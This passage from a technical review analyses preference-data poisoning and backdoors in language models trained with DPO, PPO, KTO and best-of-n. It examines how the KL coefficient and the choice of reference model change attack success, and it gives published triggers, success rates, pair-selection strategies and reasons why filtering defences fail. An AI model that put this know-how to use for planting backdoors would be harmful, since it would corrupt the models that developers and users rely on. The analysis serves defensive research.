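Under plain gradient descent, the lower $\beta$ moves the policy less than the higher one until about $t=100$, and more after that. Experiments stopped at different points could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a low $\beta$ helps the attacker. With a rescaling optimiser, the lower $\beta$ always moves the policy further, but the difference is negligible at $t=1$ and almost sevenfold at $t=1{,}000$. Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSProp and thousands of updates, the conditions in which a lower $\beta$ should matter most.

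Real training differs from this description because the pairs share parameters. At a large $\beta$, the weights of the clean pairs shrink as the policy fits them, so pairs it has not yet fitted supply a larger share of the gradient. Suppose 5% of pairs are poisoned and still have a weight of 0.5, while the clean pairs have reached $\beta\Delta=2$ and a weight of 0.12. The poisoned pairs then supply about 18% of the total weight. A large $\beta$ reduces the gap needed to fit each pair, but a small group of poisoned pairs can still influence the updates.

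### Random pairs, selected pairs and the 0.5% figure

Poison scores rose with more epochs and with lower $\beta$. The table gives the clean-reward poison score after two and five epochs at $\beta=0.1$. An attacker picked the "selected" pairs using a model already trained on the clean data.

| Model and choice of pairs | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, random | −0.20 → 0.08 | −0.04 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 3.02 | 2.12 → 4.26 |
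| Llama 2, selected | 0.78 → 2.46 | 1.32 → 2.95 | 5.42 → 5.55 | 4.93 → 5.80 |
| Mistral, random | 0.35 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.58 | 1.63 → 3.01 | 1.57 → 3.57 |
| Mistral, selected | 0.29 → 1.62 | 3.59 → 4.57 | 5.69 → 6.22 | 6.65 → 6.85 |
| Gemma, random | 0.23 → −0.12 | −0.40 → 1.80 | 4.72 → 5.25 | 5.90 → 6.27 |
| Gemma, selected | 2.65 → 2.49 | 5.33 → 5.00 | 6.01 → 5.98 | 6.11 → 7.23 |

After two epochs with 4% random poisoning, the score is 0.41 for Llama 2 and 4.72 for Gemma. Both models were trained with the same $\beta$, learning rate and number of pairs, so a $\beta$ that appears to protect one model may not protect another.

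The claim that 0.5% poisoning is enough for DPO depends on selecting the poisoned pairs and on training length. GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 policy trained on selected pairs at 2.09 after two epochs, close to the 1.99 for random pairs. After five epochs the rating was 3.42, about the same as for 4% random poisoning (3.43). The clean reward model gave these two policies lower scores, 2.46 and 3.02. On Mistral, 0.5% selected poisoning never scored above 1.87.

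To select pairs, the attacker trains a DPO policy on clean data, ranks the pairs by $\beta\Delta$ and flips the highest, which are the pairs whose honest labels the policy learned most firmly. This may work because the selected pairs have clear-cut differences in harmfulness, so their flipped labels all push the same way, whereas random flips inherit the annotators' mistakes. The gradient formula suggests that this explanation is likelier than the flipped pairs receiving unusually large weights. All pairs start poisoned training at a weight of 0.5 and none can exceed 1, so weight alone could at most double a pair's influence, while selection cuts the number of pairs needed by much more than half.

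The attacker also needs a model similar to the victim's. Llama 2's most influential pairs barely overlapped with Mistral's or Gemma's, while those two models shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Further filtering the selected pairs by how closely their gradients matched the average usually weakened the attack at low poisoning rates.

The 0.5% figure for DPO therefore comes from selected pairs, while the 4% figure for PPO comes from random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that both methods need about 4% to 5% poisoned pairs when the pairs are chosen at random. They suspect that PPO's two learning stages weaken the effect of selection, since choosing pairs by reward difference hadn't made Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO more efficient.

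Their appendix compares PPO and DPO directly on 10% random poisoning, with $\beta=0.1$ for both. The PPO pipeline had one epoch of reward modelling and one of PPO, and DPO had two epochs. The two methods showed similar levels of poisoning when scored with the clean reward model. But 10% is well above the rate at which either attack begins to work, so the test could easily miss a difference in thresholds. Using the same $\beta$ also doesn't guarantee that the two methods constrain the policy equally.

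### Later attacks on DPO

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, designed poisoned training data that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. With supervised fine-tuning, their attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of held-out triggered inputs. They then tried DPO on public SFT checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training LoRA adapters for one epoch on preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the target was an unsolicited negative remark about AI.

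Attack success rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia and from 1% to 7% for Qwen. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once and do not state $\beta$. They also measured how often each model gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the rejected one on the poisoned pairs. This share rose from 6.5% before DPO to 98.7% afterwards for Pythia, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. Both models had learned to rank the poisoned pairs as the attacker wanted, but they mostly didn't produce the target on new prompts.

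Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's relative objective may be responsible. This is plausible because the gap between a pair's responses can widen just because the rejected one becomes less likely. In a jailbreak backdoor, most answers either comply or refuse, so making refusals less likely tends to make compliance more likely. But for a prompt about AI, a model that avoids one neutral answer can still give many others.

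Lowering $\beta$ might then help this attacker less than it helped the one in the Llama 2 sweep, because a wider gap between the two log ratios could come mostly from suppressing rejected answers. Logging the ratios separately on held-out triggered prompts would show whether this happens. The 98.7% figure can't show this, because a pair counts as learned once the attacker's response is ahead by any amount.

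Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a much weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can only write prompts and upvote or downvote responses. In one experiment, the user asks the model to flip a coin and reply either that a "wag" is an African animal or that no such species exists, then upvotes the false answer. The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B at $\beta=0.1$ with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model picked the false claim in a two-option question 51% of the time, up from 5%. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the attack prompts raised this rate to 65%.

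With DPO on the same data, the model picked the false claim 11% of the time, although the wording could also mean a rise of 11 percentage points. Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable, but DPO was far less affected on this measure. The contrast is smaller on open-ended questions. The DPO model gave the false claim in 5% of answers, while KTO had little effect on questions about invented entities until there were thousands of poisoned examples.

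Hillel and colleagues say they matched DPO's hyperparameters to KTO's as closely as possible, which suggests a $\beta$ of 0.1, but they don't state the value. Even if $\beta$ was the same, the two losses use it differently. The coin-flip prompt may also suit DPO badly. If the model already gives the false sentence about half the time, that sentence's log-probability can rise by only about 0.7 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, a 90% implied preference needs a gap of 22 nats, so almost all of it must come from suppressing the true sentence, which teaches the model little about wags.

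These runs were also short. With an effective batch size of 33, the standard KTO setup made about 61 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Two epochs in Pathmanathan and colleagues' setup made about 5,300 updates at $1.41\times10^{-5}$. If the optimisers move each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, the longer run could move it about twelve times as far. The comparison is crude because the adapters differ in rank, but with so few updates at this learning rate, the toy calculation predicts almost no difference between $\beta$ values.

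Hillel and colleagues' main sweeps varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data. On false financial news, with KTO, the attack's success depended mostly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and 100 were enough for a measurable effect. With 100 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time, against 34% with no poison. They suggest that clean feedback on unrelated subjects does little to cancel a consistent poisoned signal, which also fits the DPO formula.

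### Flipping the fewest labels

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* appears to reach the opposite conclusion about $\beta$. It uses a log-linear model in which flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. In this model, an attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. The paper concludes that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so more flips may be needed.

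The clean gradient also contains $\beta$, which changes the reading of this bound. Writing it out for pairs $i$ with feature differences $\delta_i$ gives

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta} = \frac12\,\Big\|\,\frac{\lambda}{\beta}(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{ref}) - \sum_i \sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\,\delta_i\Big\|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap at the target policy. The outer $\beta$ has cancelled from the sum over pairs. What grows as $\beta$ shrinks is the ridge term in $\lambda$, which standard DPO lacks. Without it, $\beta$ acts only through the weights $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)$, and its effect can go either way. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the Llama 2 sweep.

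The paper tests its attacks by planting a known set of flips in real data and trying to recover it. The pairs came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and were represented by fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language model. With seven flips hidden among 50 pairs, both of the paper's algorithms found exactly the seven planted flips. The retrained policy ended about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the intended target. The main sweeps varied the number of flips and a setting of one search algorithm but did not vary $\beta$.

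For a neural network, flipping a label still shifts the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients, but this difference changes with the parameters. If an attacker makes the gradients cancel at the target, training could stop there but is not guaranteed to reach it.

Of the four studies, only Pathmanathan et al. report a sweep over $\beta$ in poisoned DPO training. Wu et al. and Hillel et al. don't state the $\beta$ they used for DPO, so we can't tell from their success rates whether the penalty helped or hindered the attack.

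### Finding the flipped labels

A defender might instead try to remove poisoned pairs before training. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested filters that had worked on image classifiers. One looked for examples with unusual internal representations in the model, and another looked for clusters of unusual gradients. Neither found most of the poisoned pairs. The mostly poisoned clusters contained only one to five pairs each.

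They also tried dropping the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, expecting a small group of wrong labels to be hard to fit. On Mistral with 5% poisoning, this missed most of the poisoned pairs. Dropping the lowest-loss pairs caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by DPO score, but few of those chosen at random or by gradient direction.

Wu and colleagues found the same reversal in supervised fine-tuning. After two epochs, poisoned outputs almost always had lower loss than clean ones on all three tasks, so a high-loss filter caught almost none of the poisoned outputs. A consistent trigger paired with a consistent answer is easier to learn than honest data, which contain hard cases and disagreements. A low-loss filter might have worked well there, but it would also discard the clean examples that are easiest to learn.

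In DPO, $\beta$ affects these filters indirectly. For a given policy, the order of pairs by loss depends only on $\Delta$, so changing $\beta$ doesn't change the ranking. But an absolute loss cutoff doesn't carry over to a run with a different $\beta$. A gap of 5 nats gives a loss of 0.47 at $\beta=0.1$, not far below the starting value of 0.69, but 0.007 at $\beta=1$.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* offers a different kind of protection, a certificate that no attack with at most $K$ flips can bring the gradient at the target within a given tolerance of zero. One version compares the size of $g^\dagger$ with $\sqrt{K}$ times the spectral norm of the matrix of flip vectors, which measures how strongly the flips can combine in one direction. The outer $\beta$ cancels here too if the ridge term and the tolerance are ignored. The certificate applies to log-linear policies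 and one specified target, so a developer who doesn't know the attacker's target can't use it directly.

### Clean quality and a changing beta

A developer would not deploy every policy in a $\beta$ sweep. In the 2024 study of overoptimisation in direct alignment algorithms, DPO policies often reached their best quality before the end of the first epoch. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained for two to five epochs at $\beta=0.1$ without measuring clean quality. Some of their most heavily poisoned policies, including the five-epoch Llama 2 policy that produced the 0.5% figure, may have been trained past the point where a developer would have stopped.

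Wu and colleagues measured quality by comparing the helpfulness of each model's answers with that of reference answers. Qwen's score rose from 58.2% to 76.5%, while Pythia's rose from 39.4% to 40.4%. Pythia was more strongly backdoored, but its smaller gain gave a developer less reason to adopt the data. This pattern may be a coincidence, since there were only two different models and one run of each.

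Some newer methods change $\beta$ during training. Lee and colleagues adjust it separately for each preference pair, which would complicate a poisoning experiment because the flipped pairs could end up with a different average $\beta$ from the clean ones. Pairs that share a trigger are easy to fit, so a rule that lowered $\beta$ on pairs the policy already separates well would keep their weights high and help the attacker, while one that raised $\beta$ on those pairs would cut their contribution sooner. Logging $\beta$ separately for poisoned and clean pairs would show any such difference. None of the four studies reports using a method that changes $\beta$ during training.

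## Which checkpoint serves as the reference model

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model. In the two-class formula, the target's final log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus $m/\beta$, so a checkpoint that already favours the target helps the attacker at every value of $\beta$. The reference model may be an SFT model trained on clean or poisoned data, a finished chat model, the output of the previous training round, or a copy that keeps changing during the run. Some objectives have no reference model.

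PPO and DPO usually start from a copy of the reference model, but the starting policy does not appear in the formula. The reference model determines where the optimum lies, and the starting policy affects how close a finite run gets to it.

### A clean SFT model

When the reference is an SFT model trained on trusted demonstrations, the penalty discourages departures from the behaviour learned from those demonstrations, including the low rate of the target behaviour. Most of the worked examples so far assume such a model, which shows the target behaviour at a rate of 1%.

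Experiments on clean data show how strongly a reference model's preferences persist through DPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral SFT model on about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4. Before DPO, the model gave the better response the higher probability in 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO at $\beta=0.1$, the implied reward ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, but the policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. DPO had shifted probability toward the better response on most pairs, but often not enough to overturn the reference model's ranking. At $\beta=0.005$ the policy ranked 70.4% correctly, but its answers had become worse. The reference model could keep a poisoned preference from changing the policy's ranking in the same way, so a backdoor experiment should report both accuracies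 on triggered pairs.

The starting rate of the target can also be seen in poisoned runs. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, attacked 22 models, using DPO after a clean SFT stage in their main experiments. In one of their attacks, the trigger is the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt, and the preferred response mentions a chosen entity, such as Tesla. They varied the poisoning rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the entity's frequency $f$ rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, the fit was

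$$\log f = 143\,r - 7.41$$

The intercept corresponds to a frequency of 0.06%, which matches the five mentions of Tesla in 8,552 answers from a cleanly tuned model. Each percentage point of poison adds about 1.4 nats, much as $m/\beta$ does in the two-class formula. DPO with consistently flipped labels has no finite optimum, so the effect of the poisoning rate probably reflects how far one epoch could move the policy.

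An entity's starting rate only partly explains how well the attack works. At 3% poisoning, Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump, the most common of the four entities in its clean answers, in about 86% of triggered answers, compared with 14% for Starbucks, the rarest. With Qwen-1.5-14B, however, Starbucks was the most successful target, at 97.5%, even though it never appeared in the model's clean answers.

### An SFT model trained on poisoned data

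Many pipelines train the SFT model on the preferred responses from the preference dataset. If an attacker has flipped a pair, the SFT model trains on the attacker's response, contaminating it as a reference. Rando and Tramèr poisoned SFT in this way, whereas Wang and colleagues kept SFT clean in their experiments on longer answers.

Suppose contamination has raised the reference model's target rate on triggered prompts from 1% to 20%, which raises its log-odds from −4.60 to −1.39. With a margin of 2 and $\beta=1$, PPO's optimum has log-odds of 0.61, so the policy produces the target about 65% of the time. With the 1% reference, the same margin and coefficient would give a rate of only 7%, and reaching 65% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.38. In this example, contaminating the reference helps the attacker as much as cutting $\beta$ by more than 60% would.

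On a triggered prompt, moving from 20% to 65% gives a KL of about 0.5 nats, while moving from 1% to 65% gives 2.3. A developer who measured realised KL only from the contaminated reference would therefore conclude that the policy had barely moved.

When the reference model is contaminated, a heavier KL penalty preserves the poisoned behavior, even if the developer's reward model is unpoisoned and has a margin of 2 against the target.

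| $\beta$ | 1% reference, poisoned reward | 20% reference, poisoned reward | 20% reference, honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 27% | 14% |
| 1 | 7% | 65% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 97% | 0.2% |

In the last column, the heaviest penalty leaves the most poison, because it discourages the policy from abandoning the target, just as a penalty with a clean reference discourages a clean policy from adopting it. Advice to raise $\beta$ as a defence therefore assumes a clean reference. With a contaminated reference, the best $\beta$ depends on whether the reward model is also poisoned, which the developer may not know.

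The honest reward also acts only on prompts that appear in training. If the developer removes every triggered prompt before PPO, neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts directly on the model's responses to the trigger, so the backdoor learned during SFT may survive at any $\beta$ unless training on other prompts erases it.

SFT can heavily contaminate a reference model. Fu and colleagues ran their entity attack at both the SFT and preference stages and compared the results. They measured attack success as the share of triggered answers that mention the entity, minus the share for a cleanly tuned model, averaged over four entities.

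| Model | Poison at the preference stage | Poison at the SFT stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.9% | 96.7% |

It is unclear from the description of this test whether clean preference tuning followed the poisoned SFT stage. Based on the formula, such tuning might not be enough to suppress the target. If the reference produces the target 86.4% of the time, an honest margin of 2 at $\beta=1$ would lower the rate only to 46%. Getting it below 1% with the same margin would take a $\beta$ of about 0.31 or less.

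### An aligned chat model

A developer can instead use a finished chat model as the reference, either to tune that model further or to guide a different one. The penalty then protects the refusals and other habits learned in the earlier alignment training.

If a chat model used as the reference gives harmful answers to 0.01% of triggered prompts instead of 1%, its log-odds are −9.2. With a margin of 2, the target reaches 50% at a $\beta$ of about 0.22, roughly half the value for the 1% reference. If the policy also starts from the chat model, PPO samples a harmful answer a hundredth as often, which may be the greater obstacle. The benefit is limited to behaviour that alignment training suppressed. A chat model may be no less likely than an SFT model to praise a brand or write longer answers.

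In DPO, a reference that differs from the starting policy changes the weight of each pair from the first step. Suppose the policy starts at a 1% target rate, the reference is at 0.01%, and a flipped pair prefers a target response. The policy then favours the target by 4.6 nats more than the reference does. At $\beta=1$ the pair's weight starts at about 0.01, as if the policy had already largely learned the label, compared with 0.5 when the reference is the starting policy. At $\beta=0.1$ it starts at 0.39, which gives little protection against the flipped label. If the same rates hold on clean prompts, a pair that correctly prefers a safe response starts with a weight of 0.99 at $\beta=1$.

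Large coefficients can work well with a suitable chat reference, at least on clean data. Liu and colleagues used two chat models as references for tuning two SFT models. The table gives each reference's best score over several values of $\beta$, on a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of a strong model.

| SFT model being tuned | Score before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
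|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the stronger chat model, but Mistral-7B did better with the instruct model from its own family as the reference. Tulu-2-7B, which is built on Llama 2, did better with the Llama reference. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference helps only when it is similar enough to the model being tuned, though they have no good measure of similarity.

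The best coefficient also depended on the reference. When each model was its own reference, Mistral-7B did best at $\beta=0.01$ and Tulu-2-7B at 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier recipes for these two models had used. With its better chat reference, each did best at $\beta=1$. A consistently flipped pair loses half its gradient after 1.1 nats of movement at $\beta=1$, but only after about 110 nats at $\beta=0.01$. A good chat reference might therefore let a developer restrain poisoned pairs much more tightly without losing quality. Liu and colleagues trained only on ordinary preference data, so nobody has shown that this works against an attack. The strong penalty would also protect any backdoor already in the chat model.

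Anyone comparing references in a poisoning experiment should therefore repeat the $\beta$ sweep for each one. With a single shared coefficient, the experiment would compare a well-tuned pipeline with one that no developer would choose.

### The previous round's model

Developers often tune in rounds, collecting new preferences on the latest policy and training again. If each round takes the previous round's output as its reference, the penalty protects the latest behaviour, including any backdoor acquired along the way. The allowed shifts also add up. After $k$ rounds with the same margin, the log-odds have risen by

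$$k\,\frac{m}{\beta}$$

which is the shift from one round at $\beta/k$. With a margin of 2 and $\beta=1$, a 1% target rises to 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three. A single round at $\beta=1$ with the original SFT model as reference would stop at 7% however long it ran.

KL measured round by round understates the total movement. In this example, the three rounds moved the policy by about 0.08, 0.34 and 0.42 nats on a triggered prompt, which sum to 0.84, but the final policy is 3.2 nats from the original SFT model. The KL divergences between successive checkpoints do not sum to the divergence between the first and last, so the original checkpoint must be kept for measurement even when training no longer uses it.

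### Best-of-Venom: three rounds without a KL term

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao et al., 2024) attacks a pipeline that works in rounds and has no explicit KL penalty. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively. The attack uses no trigger, so it targets every prompt.

The poisoned data came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which rewrote preferred replies so that they mentioned the entity with the desired sentiment. Three kinds of poisoned pair taught the reward model to prefer:

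- a reply with the desired mention over an ordinary rejected reply;
- a reply with the desired mention over one that mentioned the entity with the opposite sentiment;
- an ordinary rejected reply over one with the opposite sentiment.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 such pairs (1%) to about 349,000 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and 2,000 (4.6%) to a 44,000-pair helpfulness set from Anthropic. They also added the poisoned replies to the SFT data, where these made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the total, respectively.

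The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and the reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5. After SFT, the policy went through three rounds of best-of-$n$ training with $n=32$. In each round, it generated 32 replies to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest, as if that reply were a new demonstration. Each round started from the model that the previous one produced.

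On the Anthropic data, the poisoned reward models scored the poisoned reply higher than the originally preferred reply in 87.8% of pairs, compared with 22.2% for a clean reward model. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so routine checks would not have revealed the attack.

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six entities, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if desired mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked replies after the third round. Eighteen attacks succeeded. Positive mentions were easier to plant than negative ones, appearing in at least 95% of replies for all six entities on the Anthropic data and for four of six on the Stanford data. In five cases, the final rate of negative mentions was 3% or lower.

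Every attack succeeded when the SFT model already produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. Success also seemed to require a reward model that preferred the poisoned reply in at least 82.8% of pairs, although one attack passed the 10% mark with a reward model that did so in 71.4%. These thresholds come from 24 attacks that poisoned both stages together, so they don't isolate the effect of poisoning either stage alone.

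If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a preference of 82.8% means that the average poisoned reply scores about 1.3 standard deviations above the average ordinary one. The best of 31 ordinary replies scores about 2.1 standard deviations above average, so it would usually beat a single average poisoned reply. This plausibly explains the high bar for the reward model, since one that only mildly favours the target may almost never select it.

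Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated an attack on SFT alone by re-ranking the poisoned policies' replies with a clean reward model. The clean model picked few replies with the desired mention after SFT and after the first round. It picked them often only once most of the 32 candidates contained the mention. The researchers suggest using separate sources for SFT and reward data. But they didn't retrain on the clean model's picks, so the test doesn't show how three rounds with a clean reward model would change a contaminated policy. On the Stanford data, the clean model preferred the poisoned rewrites to the original replies in 64.7% of pairs, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes better than the average Reddit user.

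### The limit built into best-of-n

Best-of-n training has a limit even without a KL term. It can return a particular reply $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is $y$, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the probability of a single draw. Therefore

$$\pi_{new}(y\mid x) \le n\,\pi_{old}(y\mid x), \qquad \log\frac{\pi_{new}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{old}(y\mid x)} \le \log n$$

For $n=32$, the log ratio of any reply can rise by at most 3.47 nats in a round. The KL divergence is an average of these log ratios, so it has the same upper bound. If no two replies tie in score, its exact value is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 2.5 nats.

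The bound does not depend on the reward margin. In PPO, a large enough margin can outweigh any penalty, but in best-of-32, a reward model that prefers the target by a huge margin moves the policy no further than one that always ranks it first by a small margin. The bound assumes that fine-tuning copies the selected replies exactly, and a real run could overshoot.

The limit is relative to the model that generated the candidates, so it accumulates when each round starts from the last. After three rounds the ceiling is $3\log 32$, about 10.4 nats, and a reply can become 32,768 times as likely. If the reward model picks the target whenever it appears among the candidates, a target with initial rate $p$ reaches after $k$ rounds

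$$p_k = 1-(1-p)^{n^k}$$

| Initial rate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 28% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% | 96% |

The 5.3% threshold is therefore not a limit of the method. With a perfectly poisoned reward model, even a target that appears once in 10,000 replies would dominate by the third round. The real reward models were less reliable, so the starting rate mattered more. At 5.3%, a batch of 32 contains 1.7 desired mentions on average, so on most prompts the reward model has at least one to select.

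For a rare target, PPO with a margin of 2 would allow the same 10.4-nat shift at a $\beta$ of about 0.19. A developer could stop the shift from accumulating by drawing candidates from the original SFT model in every round. This would keep the total under 3.47 nats but lose most of the benefit of repeated rounds.

### References that move during training

In addition to any KL penalty, PPO uses clipping to keep each update near the previous policy that generated the batch, as *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, and GRPO does something similar. This stabilises training. In the experiments of *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), runs collapsed when the limit was measured from a recomputed policy instead of the one that had produced the responses. Like the best-of-n limit, this limit applies to each step and does not bound the total distance from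 the SFT model. A GRPO run without a KL term has no other limit, so the SFT model affects the outcome only as a starting point.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), a form of DPO whose reference model changes during training. The soft version blends the policy's parameters into the reference after every step, with weight $\alpha$. The hard version replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every $\tau$ steps.

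In ordinary DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses usually fall, and the lost probability goes to text outside the training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this is hard to reverse because the loss flattens as the policy moves away from the reference. Updating the reference resets the log ratios to or near zero and restores the curvature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says a fixed reference grows "stale" because the rising penalty eventually blocks further improvement.

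TR-DPO outperformed DPO on ordinary preference data, raising the win rates of Llama 3 models on a general benchmark by 9.5 points. Applying the same idea to IPO, a related method, added 15.1 points. Smaller Pythia models did best with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, or with $\tau=512$. At the same KL from the original SFT model, policies trained with a moving reference got better ratings for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. This is further evidence that distance from the SFT model is not the only thing that matters.

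A fixed reference slows an attacker's progress, and TR-DPO removes that obstacle by updating the reference during training. In the single-pair calculation from the discussion of DPO, a run with $\beta=1$ moves the policy 6.9 nats by $t=1{,}000$, because the pair's weight shrinks as the policy learns it. If the policy replaces the reference after every 100 units of $t$, each of the ten segments moves it 4.6 nats, for a total of 46. The soft update phases out the original reference even faster. With $\alpha=0.5$, the original SFT model makes up less than 0.1% of the reference after ten steps.

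The resets also restore the weights of clean pairs that the policy has already fitted, which keeps the poisoned pairs' share of the gradient closer to their share of the data. The calculation shows that a moving reference allows more total movement, but not whether a poisoned run would end with a stronger backdoor relative to its clean behaviour. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested robustness to jailbreak prompts but used no poisoned preference data.

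### Objectives without a reference

A reference model doubles the memory and forward passes that DPO needs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), and several newer methods do without it. Removing the reference from the DPO loss leaves $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the implied reward. Liu and colleagues prove that training on this loss corresponds to maximising reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. With $N$ possible responses and a uniform distribution $u$ over them,

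$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|u) = \log N - H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalising distance from a reference that gives every string of text equal probability. The penalty protects variety and nothing that the SFT model learned. Only the starting point and the optimisation budget keep the policy near its SFT checkpoint.

In clean experiments with Mistral-7B, this objective scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO. Its best coefficient was 100, ten thousand times DPO's. Its answers averaged 745 tokens, while DPO's averaged 359. Liu and colleagues think the large coefficient helps prevent degenerate text.

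Removing the reference also changes how much weight each pair gets at the start of training. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Without a reference, the starting weight depends on how the policy already ranks the two responses, and labels that contradict that ranking get more weight. Suppose 5% of pairs are flipped, the policy considers safe responses 99 times as likely as target ones on every prompt, and $\beta=1$. A flipped pair then starts with a weight of 0.99 and an unflipped one with 0.01, so the flipped pairs get about 84% of the total weight. Real responses differ in length and wording, which would blur the effect, and some methods average log-probabilities over tokens, which would shrink it.

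Fu and colleagues compared five methods on Llama-2-7B under poisoning. The attacker flipped preference pairs so that a trigger made answers less helpful or less harmless. Attack success here is how much lower a reward model scores the poisoned model's answers to triggered prompts than a cleanly tuned model's, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column gives the average absolute change in score on prompts without the trigger.

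| Method | Reference | Other differences from DPO | Drop with trigger | Change without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | None | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | Fixed | Squared loss with a finite goal | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | Fixed | Corrects for an assumed share of wrong labels | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | None | Averages log-probabilities over tokens, requires a margin | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | None | Hinge loss, plus a likelihood term on preferred responses | 28.4 | 4.6 |

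The two methods without a reference were about as vulnerable as DPO. This is evidence against the explanation *LLM Hypnosis* gives for its feedback attack, that it succeeded because training optimised preferences relative to a reference policy. Comparing two responses seems to be enough for such an attack to work. Fu and colleagues describe rDPO as more vulnerable, but its average drop is slightly smaller than DPO's, and differences of one or two points between single runs mean little. On Llama-3-8B, changing only the trigger, from a common question to the word "SUDO", raised the success of the Tesla attack from 5.6% to 96.6%.

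IPO is the only clear exception, and the loss offers a possible reason. For each pair it minimises

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log ratios, as in DPO, and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$ (it has nothing to do with the update interval in TR-DPO). Even if every label favours the target, the best gap is finite, unlike in standard DPO. At $\tau=0.1$ it is 5 nats, enough to raise a target from 1% to 60% if the two classes cover all responses. IPO's coefficient can therefore hold back a backdoor by itself, provided that the reference is clean.

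The evidence for IPO is weak. On prompts without the trigger, its answers changed the most, by 21 points for helpfulness, compared with 12 for DPO. If that change was a decline, part of the measured drop came from general damage, and the effect specific to the trigger was only about 8 points. The study's table of hyperparameters lists no $\beta$ for DPO and no equivalent for the other methods, so the result may reflect the chosen coefficients as much as the losses.

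*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, a workshop paper by Thomas Baumann, applies Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, and questions the robustness of all four. Only ORPO lacks a reference model, but it also adds a likelihood term that trains the policy directly on preferred responses. For a flipped pair, that term works like SFT on the attacker's demonstration. This should help the attacker, given how effective SFT poisoning was in PoisonBench, but SLiC-HF has a similar term and was no more vulnerable than DPO. Comparing ORPO with DPO therefore can't isolate the effect of removing the reference model.

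### An experiment that isolates the reference

None of these studies changes only the reference model under poisoned preferences. PoisonBench comes closest, but it changes the loss function along with the reference, or moves the poison to a different stage of training.

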